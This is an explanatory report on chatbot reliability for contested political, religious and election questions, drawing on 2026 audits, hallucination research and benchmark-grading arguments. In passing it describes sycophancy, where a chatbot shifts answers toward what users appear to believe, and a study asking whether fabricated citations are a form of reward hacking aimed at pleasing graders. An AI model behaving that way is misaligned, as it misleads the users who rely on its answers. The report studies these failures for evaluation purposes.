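# How reliable chatbots are on contested religious, political and historical questions, and how users learn when to trust them

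## What would a reliable answer to a contested question be?

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and some of the questions they ask are contested. A question is contested when informed people or whole communities disagree about the facts, their interpretation or the values at stake. Examples include whom to vote for and whether a religion is true.

Researchers mostly test chatbots' answers by audit, putting a fixed set of questions to them and grading the answers by stated rules. The results vary widely. *AI and Elections*, by the US elections group States United, reports on common voter questions put to ChatGPT and Google's AI search in early 2026. It found no verifiable factual error in any of 402 responses, though at least 79 were bare lists of links, which leave little room for error. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an article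 from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites research by Forum AI that found a material flaw in 90% of cases. Both figures concern the same midterm elections, and both could be right, because States United counted only false statements, while Forum AI also counted a clear partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets.

A percentage means little without an explanation of what counts as a good answer. Accuracy and balance are both part of that. Trust is a separate matter, because users can accept a bad answer or reject a good one. Ideally, their trust would be calibrated, meaning high where answers are usually right and low where they are often wrong. This is hard to achieve. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, only 20% of US adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

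### Who is asking, and about what

About half of US adults (49%) use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Use is much more common among adults under 30 (66%) than among those aged 65 and over (23%).

Many children start using chatbots before their teens. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a survey by the organisation Common Sense Media for the US broadcaster NPR. Nearly half of the 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, and by age 13 nearly three-quarters of children had. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts the figure for teenagers at four in five. An earlier Pew survey, cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*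 (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots in 2025, and nearly one in three used them every day. The difference between 64% and four in five may reflect a year's growth or different survey questions.

News is a much smaller use. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before. 65% never did, and only 1% preferred to get their news from chatbots. But people also see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults come across these summaries at least sometimes, and in the February survey 60% said they read them.

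The share of people who say they use chatbots for political information depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults told Pew in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. When Verasight asked 1,000 adults a broader question in March 2026, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves a large minority who sometimes do (*Views on AI in elections*). About 24% had used one to fact-check something they had seen or heard. A British survey cited by CSIS found similar results. In that survey, 9% had used chatbots for political information and 4.5% had used them to help decide their vote, with 14.1% open to doing so in future.

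*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the Pew survey, reports that 76% of these users sought candidates' positions on issues, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% asked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Only 40% asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. The group was 427 people, so each figure could be off by nearly six points. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) covers voters who asked for that kind of help. Yet 63% of Verasight's respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of a chatbot helping them pick a candidate.

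Good figures on how many people use AI for religion are harder to find. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans don't support AI playing a role in religion, but that result measures attitudes rather than use, and people do many things they tell pollsters they disapprove of.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. To do this, the model has to encode a great deal about the world, such as capital cities, the opening of Genesis and the usual arguments about gun control. At this stage it can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Given the start of a sentence about a saint's miracles, it might continue in the style of a devotional pamphlet or a sceptic's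 blog, since the training text contains both.

The next stage is training on human preferences. In the basic version, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This training turns a text predictor into a chatbot that answers politely and to the point, and it strongly influences how the chatbot handles contested questions. Depending on what the developers reward, a chatbot asked about abortion may give a verdict, lay out several positions, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. People tend to like being agreed with, so their ratings can also teach sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want.

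Most of the big chatbots now use web retrieval rather than answering from training alone. The software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some pages and gives the model their text along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those pages, usually with links.

Finding the right pages matters a great deal for questions about recent events. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, most of them less than a day old. In one comparison, the chatbots got 89–97% right with search on and 51–61% with it off. Across all six, over 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right page, and a chatbot that did find it nearly always extracted the right answer. The chatbots also drew on noticeably different sources for the same events. That hardly matters for a football score, but the answer to a question about a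 war may depend mostly on which pages the chatbot uses.

None of these steps includes a separate check on whether the finished sentences are true, so a chatbot can hallucinate, which means presenting a false or invented statement, quotation or source as real. A model that has learned to write plausible text can also write plausible falsehoods.

### Four kinds of question

What counts as a correct answer depends on the kind of question. CSIS distinguishes electoral logistics, such as where and when to vote, from subjective matters, and recommends that chatbots concentrate on logistics. That is sensible, but the article lists candidates' stances as potentially subjective. A candidate's stance on nuclear power is a fact about the candidate, not the chatbot's or the user's opinion. Anyone can look it up, even if the candidate has told different audiences different things. A finer division would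 help, since people ask about candidates' positions most often.

| Kind of question | Political example | Religious example | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | The registration deadline in Arizona | The wording of a verse in a named translation | It matches the record |
| Disputed fact | Who shelled a building | Whether Paul wrote the Letter to the Ephesians | It gives the evidence fairly and claims no more certainty than the evidence allows |
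| What a tradition or party holds | What a party's manifesto promises on nuclear power | Whether the Hanafi school of Islamic law permits eating crab | It matches the texts and authorities of that tradition or party |
| Value or faith | Whether abortion is wrong | Whether God exists | No test that all sides accept, though the answer may contain facts that anyone can check |

Settled facts are the easy case, but even they can cause mistakes. A registration deadline applies to one state and one election. The psalm numbered 23 in most English Bibles is number 22 in the Latin Vulgate, so a correct quotation can carry a reference that looks wrong. Some facts also change. When States United asked who was running for governor of Arizona, at least nine candidates had declared and more were still filing.

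A disputed fact has a true answer, but the public evidence may not establish it. If the evidence doesn't show who fired a shell, for example, a chatbot that flatly names a culprit has made a mistake even if the name later turns out to be right, because it has presented a guess as knowledge. A good answer sets out who blames whom, on what evidence, and how strong that evidence is. It is also a mistake to present an established fact as disputed. The Holocaust is not a disputed fact just because some people deny it, and an answer that treats it as one is false. Cases are harder to handle when the parties disagree about whether anything remains in dispute.

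Questions about what a tradition holds are easier to answer than they look. For example, Hanafi jurists forbid eating crab because fish are the only sea creatures they permit, while the Maliki school allows it. An atheist and an imam can agree on this because it is a claim about what jurists have written, not about what God wants. The answer can be checked even where the tradition is divided. Hanafi scholars disagree about whether a prawn is a fish, so the correct answer about prawns is that the school is divided. Such questions are harder when nobody can speak for the whole tradition, as in Hinduism, which has no equivalent of the Catholic catechism. The correct answer can also depend on whether the user is asking about doctrine or churchgoers' opinions, as with "What do Catholics think about contraception?"

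Questions of value and faith may have no checkable answer. Many philosophers think moral questions have true answers, and believers generally take the existence of God to be a fact like any other, but people who disagree on these questions share no test for settling them. A grader who marks "God exists" as an error has therefore taken a side. The grader can still check whether the quotations are real, whether the history is right, and whether believers and unbelievers would each recognise their own reasoning in the summary.

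Users often don't specify what kind of answer they want. Someone who asks whether crab is haram (forbidden in Islam) might want the ruling of a particular school of Islamic law, a comparison of schools, or the truth about what God forbids. The chatbot has to infer which, and an answer that is right for one of these questions can be badly wrong for another.

### False, unsupported, one-sided

An answer can fail by being false: it contains a statement that doesn't match the facts, the text or the tradition.

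A statement can also be unsupported, meaning that the cited source doesn't back it. It may still be true, but users can't confirm that by clicking the link, even though the link gave them extra confidence in it. This seems to be common. A study commissioned by *The New York Times* in early 2026, and cited by States United, found unsupported answers in 37% to 56% of cases for Google's AI search summaries, depending on the model behind them. The study used general queries, so the figure for contested questions could be higher or lower.

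The hardest failure to catch is one-sided framing, where every statement may be true but the answer favours one position by selection, wording or omission. For example, Haner's survey figures could support two opposite answers to a user who asks whether chatbots are taking over the news. One is yes, because the share of Americans who get news from them at least sometimes rose by two-thirds in a single year. The other is no, because nearly two-thirds of Americans never get news from a chatbot and only 1% prefer to. Both answers are accurate and could cite the same page, so a fact-checker would pass either one, but a reader who saw only one would miss the evidence for the other.

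Real audits have found omissions too. In the round of tests in which States United found no errors, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. All the people it named were real candidates. Such a list may be one-sided or just incomplete, depending on who is missing.

### What neutrality could mean

Anyone who calls an answer one-sided has some idea of what an even-handed one would be, and people mean at least three different things by "even-handed."

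The simplest standard is to give each side equal space and equal courtesy. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide who is right, and a grader can check it more or less by counting words. But somebody still has to decide what the sides are. An answer about God that is split evenly between Christians and atheists leaves out most of the world's religions. On matters of fact, equal space can mislead readers by giving half the answer to a claim that almost nobody who has studied the evidence believes.

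That objection leads people to favour weighting by evidence, which gives each view room in proportion to how well the evidence supports it. Wikipedia's editors follow a related rule, giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. For factual disputes, this is surely closer to what a careful person would want. But someone has to weigh the evidence, and a user who distrusts universities and newspapers will see an answer that relies on their judgement as just another partisan answer. The method also fails on questions of value, where there is often little evidence to weigh. Counting supporters instead would not solve this, because it would give the majority religion the most room.

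Another view is that a neutral answer starts from the user's own tradition. A Shia Muslim who asks how to pray wants the Shia answer. To that person, a detached survey of world religions is not neutral, because treating their faith as one among many is itself a position. One objection is that the chatbot has to know or guess the user's tradition. Another is that two neighbours could ask the same question and each have their existing beliefs confirmed.

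Fitting an answer to the user's school of Islamic law looks a lot like sycophancy, but the answer is sycophantic only if it would have changed because the user wanted something different. A Hanafi user who hopes to eat crab should still hear that the school forbids it, though a user from another school could rightly get a different answer.

Much of the time, an answer can be judged by the standard that fits the question: evidence for facts, a tradition's own sources for what it holds, and something like equal space for values. This fails when people disagree about which kind of question they are asking. Many opponents of abortion regard the humanity of the foetus as a matter of fact, and would reject equal space on it, as a historian would on the Holocaust. Many supporters of abortion rights think the moral question depends on something else. No standard is neutral between these two groups,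 so an audit that grades answers on abortion for slant has to pick a standard that isn't neutral, and a different choice could reverse the grade.

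## Why do chatbots state false things with confidence?

A chatbot has to get names, dates and quotations right, whatever standard of balance one prefers. When it gets them wrong, it often sounds just as confident as when it gets them right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

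Confident mistakes can come from gaps in the training text, the way developers grade models, a web search that returns the wrong page, or an error in the user's question.

### Facts the training text barely covers

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so the model can only learn the date from text that states it. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, so large models seldom get it wrong, but the birthday of someone known only from an obituary may appear just once.

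Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimated how much error to expect, and the 2025 paper extended the result. The estimate rests on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records every bird they see in a forest, and a fifth of the sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in that text is true.

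The proof compares generating text with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A good text generator can also be used for sorting, by checking which statements it assigns a high probability. So generating true statements is at least as hard as sorting them, and its error rate is at least roughly twice as high. Sorting is close to random guessing when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays missing from the training data.

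The result applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything, for example, makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no further training. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu's definition of hallucination covers any mismatch between the model's output and the truth. That presumably includes "I don't know", which is a very different failure for a user than a false answer.

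Measurements in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) fit the theory. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. Two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, scored about half as high on obscure subjects as on well-known ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts historical and cultural facts with little digital presence as rare, a category that includes much disputed history.

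Models also don't reliably react differently when they have nothing to draw on. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist and found that they behaved much as they do with rare real ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at errors that small open models made with at least 95% confidence. When one of them, Mistral-7B, made such an error about an obscure fact, the true answer was typically not a close alternative. The beginning of that answer had a median rank of 42nd among the possible continuations and was outside the top 100 in about a third of cases.

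### Grading that rewards a guess

Thin training text explains why a model lacks a good answer, but not why it answers anyway, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests used to compare models. Developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an automatic score, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

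On a 100-question test, a model might reliably answer 60 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it scores about 70 but makes about 30 false statements. Answering "I don't know" instead would avoid the false statements, but the model would score 60 and rank lower on the leaderboard.

Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to announce the charge in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

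p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, an arithmetic slip). A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. On the 100-question test, the guesser drops from 70 points to −20, while the honest model keeps its 60.

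The arithmetic is hard to fault, but announcing the penalty to existing models has not worked very well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that in a later version of Kalai's paper, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four still scored worse than a model that abstained on everything.

In Moon's tests of 12 versions of small open models, the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point. Moon also trained one model to abstain according to the threshold. At 0.75, it answered about 1% of the questions, but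 when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%.

One reason for such results may be that the models can't tell how likely they are to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) argues that a penalty of the same kind gives a model an incentive but not the knowledge needed to act on it. Training may also be difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which aims to train a single model to follow any threshold, discusses earlier work that found this hard. One group blamed a noisy training process, and another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty.

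None of this refutes Kalai and colleagues, who mainly propose changing the benchmarks that developers train towards. A model trained on tests that reward guessing may well keep guessing despite a penalty that first appears in a prompt. Nobody knows how much hallucination would fall if the main leaderboards changed.

Training on human preferences also encourages false confidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and chatbots trained on their preferences learn to answer that way. Moon's data show a similar effect in four families of open models. Training on preferences made the models more confident on multiple-choice questions but hardly changed their accuracy, which widened the gap between the two by about nine percentage points.

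Invented references may have a similar origin. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models trained only on text prediction and 56.7% in those with further training. Asking the further-trained models for citations made fabrication much worse, and the effect was larger than that of asking for a longer answer. A simple scoring model, using only surface features and not whether sources existed, scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time because it contained more citations.

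That looks like a model learning to please a grader who doesn't open the links. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Training to follow instructions could explain the rest, since a model trained that way will produce citations when someone asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Kalai and colleagues note that further training does reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

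The penalty scheme also needs an answer key, so it can discourage a model from inventing a verse of scripture but can't determine how confident the model should be that God exists.

### When the search finds the wrong page

Web retrieval helps with rare facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model that has learned to guess will still do so when the search turns up nothing useful.

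The most detailed evidence on retrieval comes from Suzgun and colleagues. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected stories from six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned each service's stories into 25 questions a day, each with five options, for a total of 2,100. Six chatbots answered every question with search on. The researchers later asked four of the chatbots altered questions that contained a mistake.

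| Chatbot | All questions: correct | Hindi questions: correct | Questions with a false premise: correct | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

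Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the exact scores are out of date, but the kinds of failure are more likely to last.

The scores in the first column also overstate how accurate chatbots are in ordinary use, because real users don't supply five options. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and had three language models grade the open answers. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70–71%. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

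Turning off search lowered scores far more, by between 31 points (GPT-5) and 46 points (Grok 4). Even the scores without search probably include some lucky guesses, since the standard questions had no "I don't know" option and a blind guess is right one time in five. Kalai and colleagues criticize this kind of grading.

With search on, the chatbots made 1,497 errors that the researchers could classify. In 38.8% of them, the search didn't find enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right topic but with different details, and the chatbot answered from that page. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. Three language models sorted the errors and all agreed on only 54.5% of them, so these shares are approximate, but retrieval would remain the main problem even if they were fairly inaccurate.

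Some of the "wrong page" cases are less clear-cut than the label suggests. In one, the question was how many people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. The BBC's figure was 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro found reports of 135 million for the show, 128.2 million in another count, and about 125 million for the game itself. It answered 135 million, which the grader marked wrong because it differed from the BBC's figure. The answer may have been wrong, but a user who saw only that figure would not have known that the sources disagreed.

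How often a chatbot cited sources was not a good guide to its accuracy either. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, behind Gemini 3 Pro, which cited one in 84.7% and ranked third.

Chatbots make more mistakes when the right page is hard to find, as it was in Hindi. Accuracy averaged 79.3% in Hindi, against 88.9–91.3% for the other five services, and every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi. The chatbots could read and write the language well, but their searches failed, often returning English pages on the same topic. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%, a more widely quoted figure it found on an industry site, instead of the 7% given in the BBC Hindi article.

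English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. This suggests that the chatbots favour English pages, but English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the citations, so it can't explain the whole gap. BBC Hindi also carries more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots do worse in any language, but this explains only part of the gap. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

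### When the question contains a mistake

A false premise is an untrue assumption built into the user's question. People often introduce one by misremembering a name or mixing up two events. To test how chatbots respond, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news and added a sixth answer option for rejecting the question. One altered question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and included the false detail that he had died at 84. His father was the one who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention that he was alive.

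The four chatbots in this test scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions but 19–70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at spotting false premises and still accepted them 20% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the correct final answer to only 55% of the questions, while Grok 4 flagged only 59% and got 70% right. The 55% figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. The results differ because spotting a false premise and choosing the right answer are partly separate skills, and the study scored them separately. A chatbot got credit for spotting a false premise if it pointed it out in its reasoning, whatever its final answer.

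Claude flagged 78 of its 100 false premises but answered only 46 questions correctly, so in at least 32 cases it noticed the mistake and still chose a wrong option. On the Jackson question, for example, a chatbot could notice the mix-up, look up the father's birth name and still lose the point, because the correct choice was "None of the above". Grok 4 must have chosen the right option at least 11 times without mentioning the mistake. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to its search, which often found the true facts anyway.

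Which skill matters more depends on what the user needs. Someone who only wants the right fact is better off with Grok 4's results. But someone who repeats a false story to friends is probably better off with a chatbot that flags the mistake, even if it then gets the answer wrong.

The test put deliberately tricky questions, in one language, to four chatbots over four days. Its results don't mean that GPT-5 got four out of five ordinary questions wrong. They do show that a high score on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle a muddled one.

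Suzgun and colleagues compare the problem to sycophancy, except that here the chatbot defers to the user's factual claims rather than their opinions. Retrieval can make this worse because the search starts from the user's wording, and a query based on a false story tends to bring up pages that seem to fit it.

### What matters most on contested subjects

Some contested subjects have much more good material than others. People have written so much about abortion and the existence of God that a model is unlikely to lack the main arguments, and the bigger worry is which ones it picks. There may be only a handful of independent pages about a massacre in a remote village, a small religious movement or a candidate for county office, and all the causes of error can then operate at once.

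On these thinly covered subjects, retrieval is probably the main source of errors. It caused most of the errors even in a test built on BBC stories, which other outlets repeat and search engines index well. The searches that found no relevant page tended to involve local details and less prominent people. Chatbots are best at faithfully extracting what a page states, so when the page is unreliable, they are likely to repeat its errors.

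Partisans have good reason to write about events that nobody else covers. If three of the five pages on a massacre come from one side's activists or state media, a chatbot could summarise them accurately and still give a one-sided or false answer, with links. Suzgun and colleagues did not test partisan pages, so this is an inference from how the chatbots handled ordinary ones. A chatbot that confuses two shipping statistics when it searches would probably also struggle to tell a careful human rights report from careful propaganda.

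The next cause is false premises in users' questions, because people often learn about a dispute from one side and ask in that side's terms. "Why did the army burn the village?" assumes that the army did it. If that is still in dispute, the premise is unproven rather than false, and it is likely to be harder to catch than a wrong name because there may be no page that corrects it, only pages that disagree about it.

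A chatbot that habitually guesses will state as fact, in its final answer, something the evidence only weakly supports. A model trained on tests with one right answer per question has little practice saying that nobody has established who was to blame for an event.

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, because different chatbots can make similar mistakes. In Hindi, where the right pages were hard to find, chatbots from all four companies in the study repeatedly made similar wrong substitutions.

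## How often are answers about elections and news wrong?

If failed searches cause most errors, chatbots should do worst on facts that are local, new or little reported, and elections involve many such facts. Election answers are easier to grade than most political answers because official bodies publish most of the correct answers. At least half a dozen groups graded chatbots' election answers in 2026.

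In February 2024, Angwin, Nelson and Palta reported in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that experts who tested five leading models often found the answers inaccurate or misleading. One of the models, Meta's Llama 2, wrongly answered that Californians could vote by text message, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

### The audit that found no errors

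States United tested Google's AI search and ChatGPT twice, counting a response as inaccurate if any checkable claim in it conflicted with an official state election site. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked both products how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were in six states. They found errors in 6.9% of Google's 216 responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281, or about 38 responses in all. In January and February 2026, they asked both products a longer list of questions about three of those states and found no errors in 402 responses.

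A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of getting n error-free answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. For 402 answers, 3/n is 0.7%, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. Leaving out the 79 bare lists of links raises that limit to 0.9%. Leaving out the other link lists, which Google's AI search also gave in some private-browsing sessions, would raise it further.

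A bigger weakness is that the researchers asked only about 30 different questions and repeated them many times. If a chatbot explains Michigan's registration rules correctly ten times, that is weak evidence that it knows Ohio's. If we count questions instead of answers, finding no errors on 30 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

Some of the questions were also hard to get wrong. A chatbot can't name the nearest polling place without the user's address, so the sensible answer is to refer the user to the state's lookup tool. ChatGPT mentioned an official state site in 88.2% of its answers to the polling place question, but in only 33.6% of its other answers.

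Still, the improvement is too large to be due to chance. At the autumn error rate, the 323 remaining responses would have contained about 25 errors. It is unclear how much of the drop came from better chatbots and how much from different questions.

ChatGPT also left candidates out in 35.7% of its answers about attorney general races and 28.6% of those about secretary of state races. Both products left candidates out of Arizona's crowded race for governor every time they gave a written answer. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these lists, with more than five Wikipedia links per answer about races for governor, and almost never linked to the official record of who had filed to run.

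Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, told CyberScoop that answers would also leave out third-party candidates and name only the Republican and the Democrat (*AI is getting better at election facts*). A voter could then conclude that only two people were running.

### One set of answers, three error rates

A larger audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), used harder questions and a stricter standard. In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers from six models. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me?", and five leading questions based on disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available.

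Six models answered 15 voter questions for each of ten states, giving 900 answers in English. Before grading them, the researchers wrote a full reference answer to each question from official sources. A language model flagged possible problems in the models' answers, and seven analysts then graded the answers by hand.

| Grade | Share of the 900 English answers | What the grade means |
|---|---|---|
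| Accurate and complete | 71% | Current, correct and sufficient for the question |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | The core is right, but a voter who followed the answer could run into trouble |
| Outdated | 6% | Old dates or repealed rules given as current |
| Inaccurate | 6% | Contradicts the official record or invents something |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The percentage of voter questions that chatbots get wrong depends on which answers count as wrong. Counting only the "inaccurate" row gives 6%, or about 55 answers. Adding the outdated answers raises this to 12%, or about 110, and adding the incomplete ones raises it to 29%, or about 260.

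The lowest figure, 6%, is hard to defend because it leaves out "outdated" answers, which are false for the voter who relies on them. When the researchers asked how long Arizona voters have to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot, every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days after the election. For 2026, the law allows five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline fell on Sunday the 8th, and a voter who relied on the old rule could have turned up on Tuesday the 10th, too late for the ballot to count.

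Choosing between 12% and 29% is harder. In their summary, de la Fuente and colleagues describe only the 12% as able to meaningfully mislead voters. But their grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polling station. By that definition, a voter should care about the whole 29%. Some incomplete answers left out something serious and others only a useful detail, so the share of answers that could make someone lose their vote probably lies between the two figures.

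States United would have counted outdated claims as errors, so its 0% should be compared with ISD's 12%. ISD tested other chatbots as well as ChatGPT, and it chose its states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute. The 12% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, though it is a useful warning about places where the law has just changed.

Recent changes caused many of the worst results. On four questions, between seven and nine of the 12 answers (six models in two languages) were outdated or inaccurate. All six models answered, in at least one language, that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could invalidate a Pennsylvania voter's postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Models also answered that the witness to a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary, although any adult US citizen has been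 eligible since 2024.

In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of answers fully right, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart, which suggests that the current rule was hard for any of them to find. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina, so good answers were evidently available in those states, but some models failed to produce them.

How a user asks a question also affects how complete the answer is. In Utah, postal voters should write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope, but officials can still verify a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained what happens if a voter leaves it out. Voters who don't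 know about a rule can't ask about it directly, though they would benefit most from a complete answer.

### Voters who ask in Spanish

Every model in the ISD audit did worse in Spanish.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | Under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | About 50% |
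| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Overall, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or inaccurate answers were more common in Spanish (18%, against 12% in English), but that explains only about a third of the gap. Most of the rest came from answers that got the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or a form of identification. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of the English answers were complete, against 42% of the Spanish ones. The Spanish answers left out more even though they were about as long as the English ones. Literal translation made some of them worse, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices.

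It is less clear why the models left more out. De la Fuente and colleagues don't think missing knowledge was the reason. The models may have searched less. When an answer had no citations, the model probably hadn't searched. Such answers were complete only a third of the time overall and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. On the leading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones. If the ordinary questions followed the same pattern, missing searches would explain part of the gap. That would differ from the problem Suzgun and colleagues found in Hindi, where chatbots searched but retrieved the wrong pages.

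The language gap matters more than its size suggests, because a Spanish speaker who gets an incomplete answer may also find it harder to check that answer against the official English page.

### From deadlines to candidates

An October 2026 audit by the consultancy Dewey Square Group, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found that 13.9% of seven products' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. That is close to ISD's 12%, and the two audits used similar definitions, though they asked different questions and tested partly different chatbots. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report of the results.

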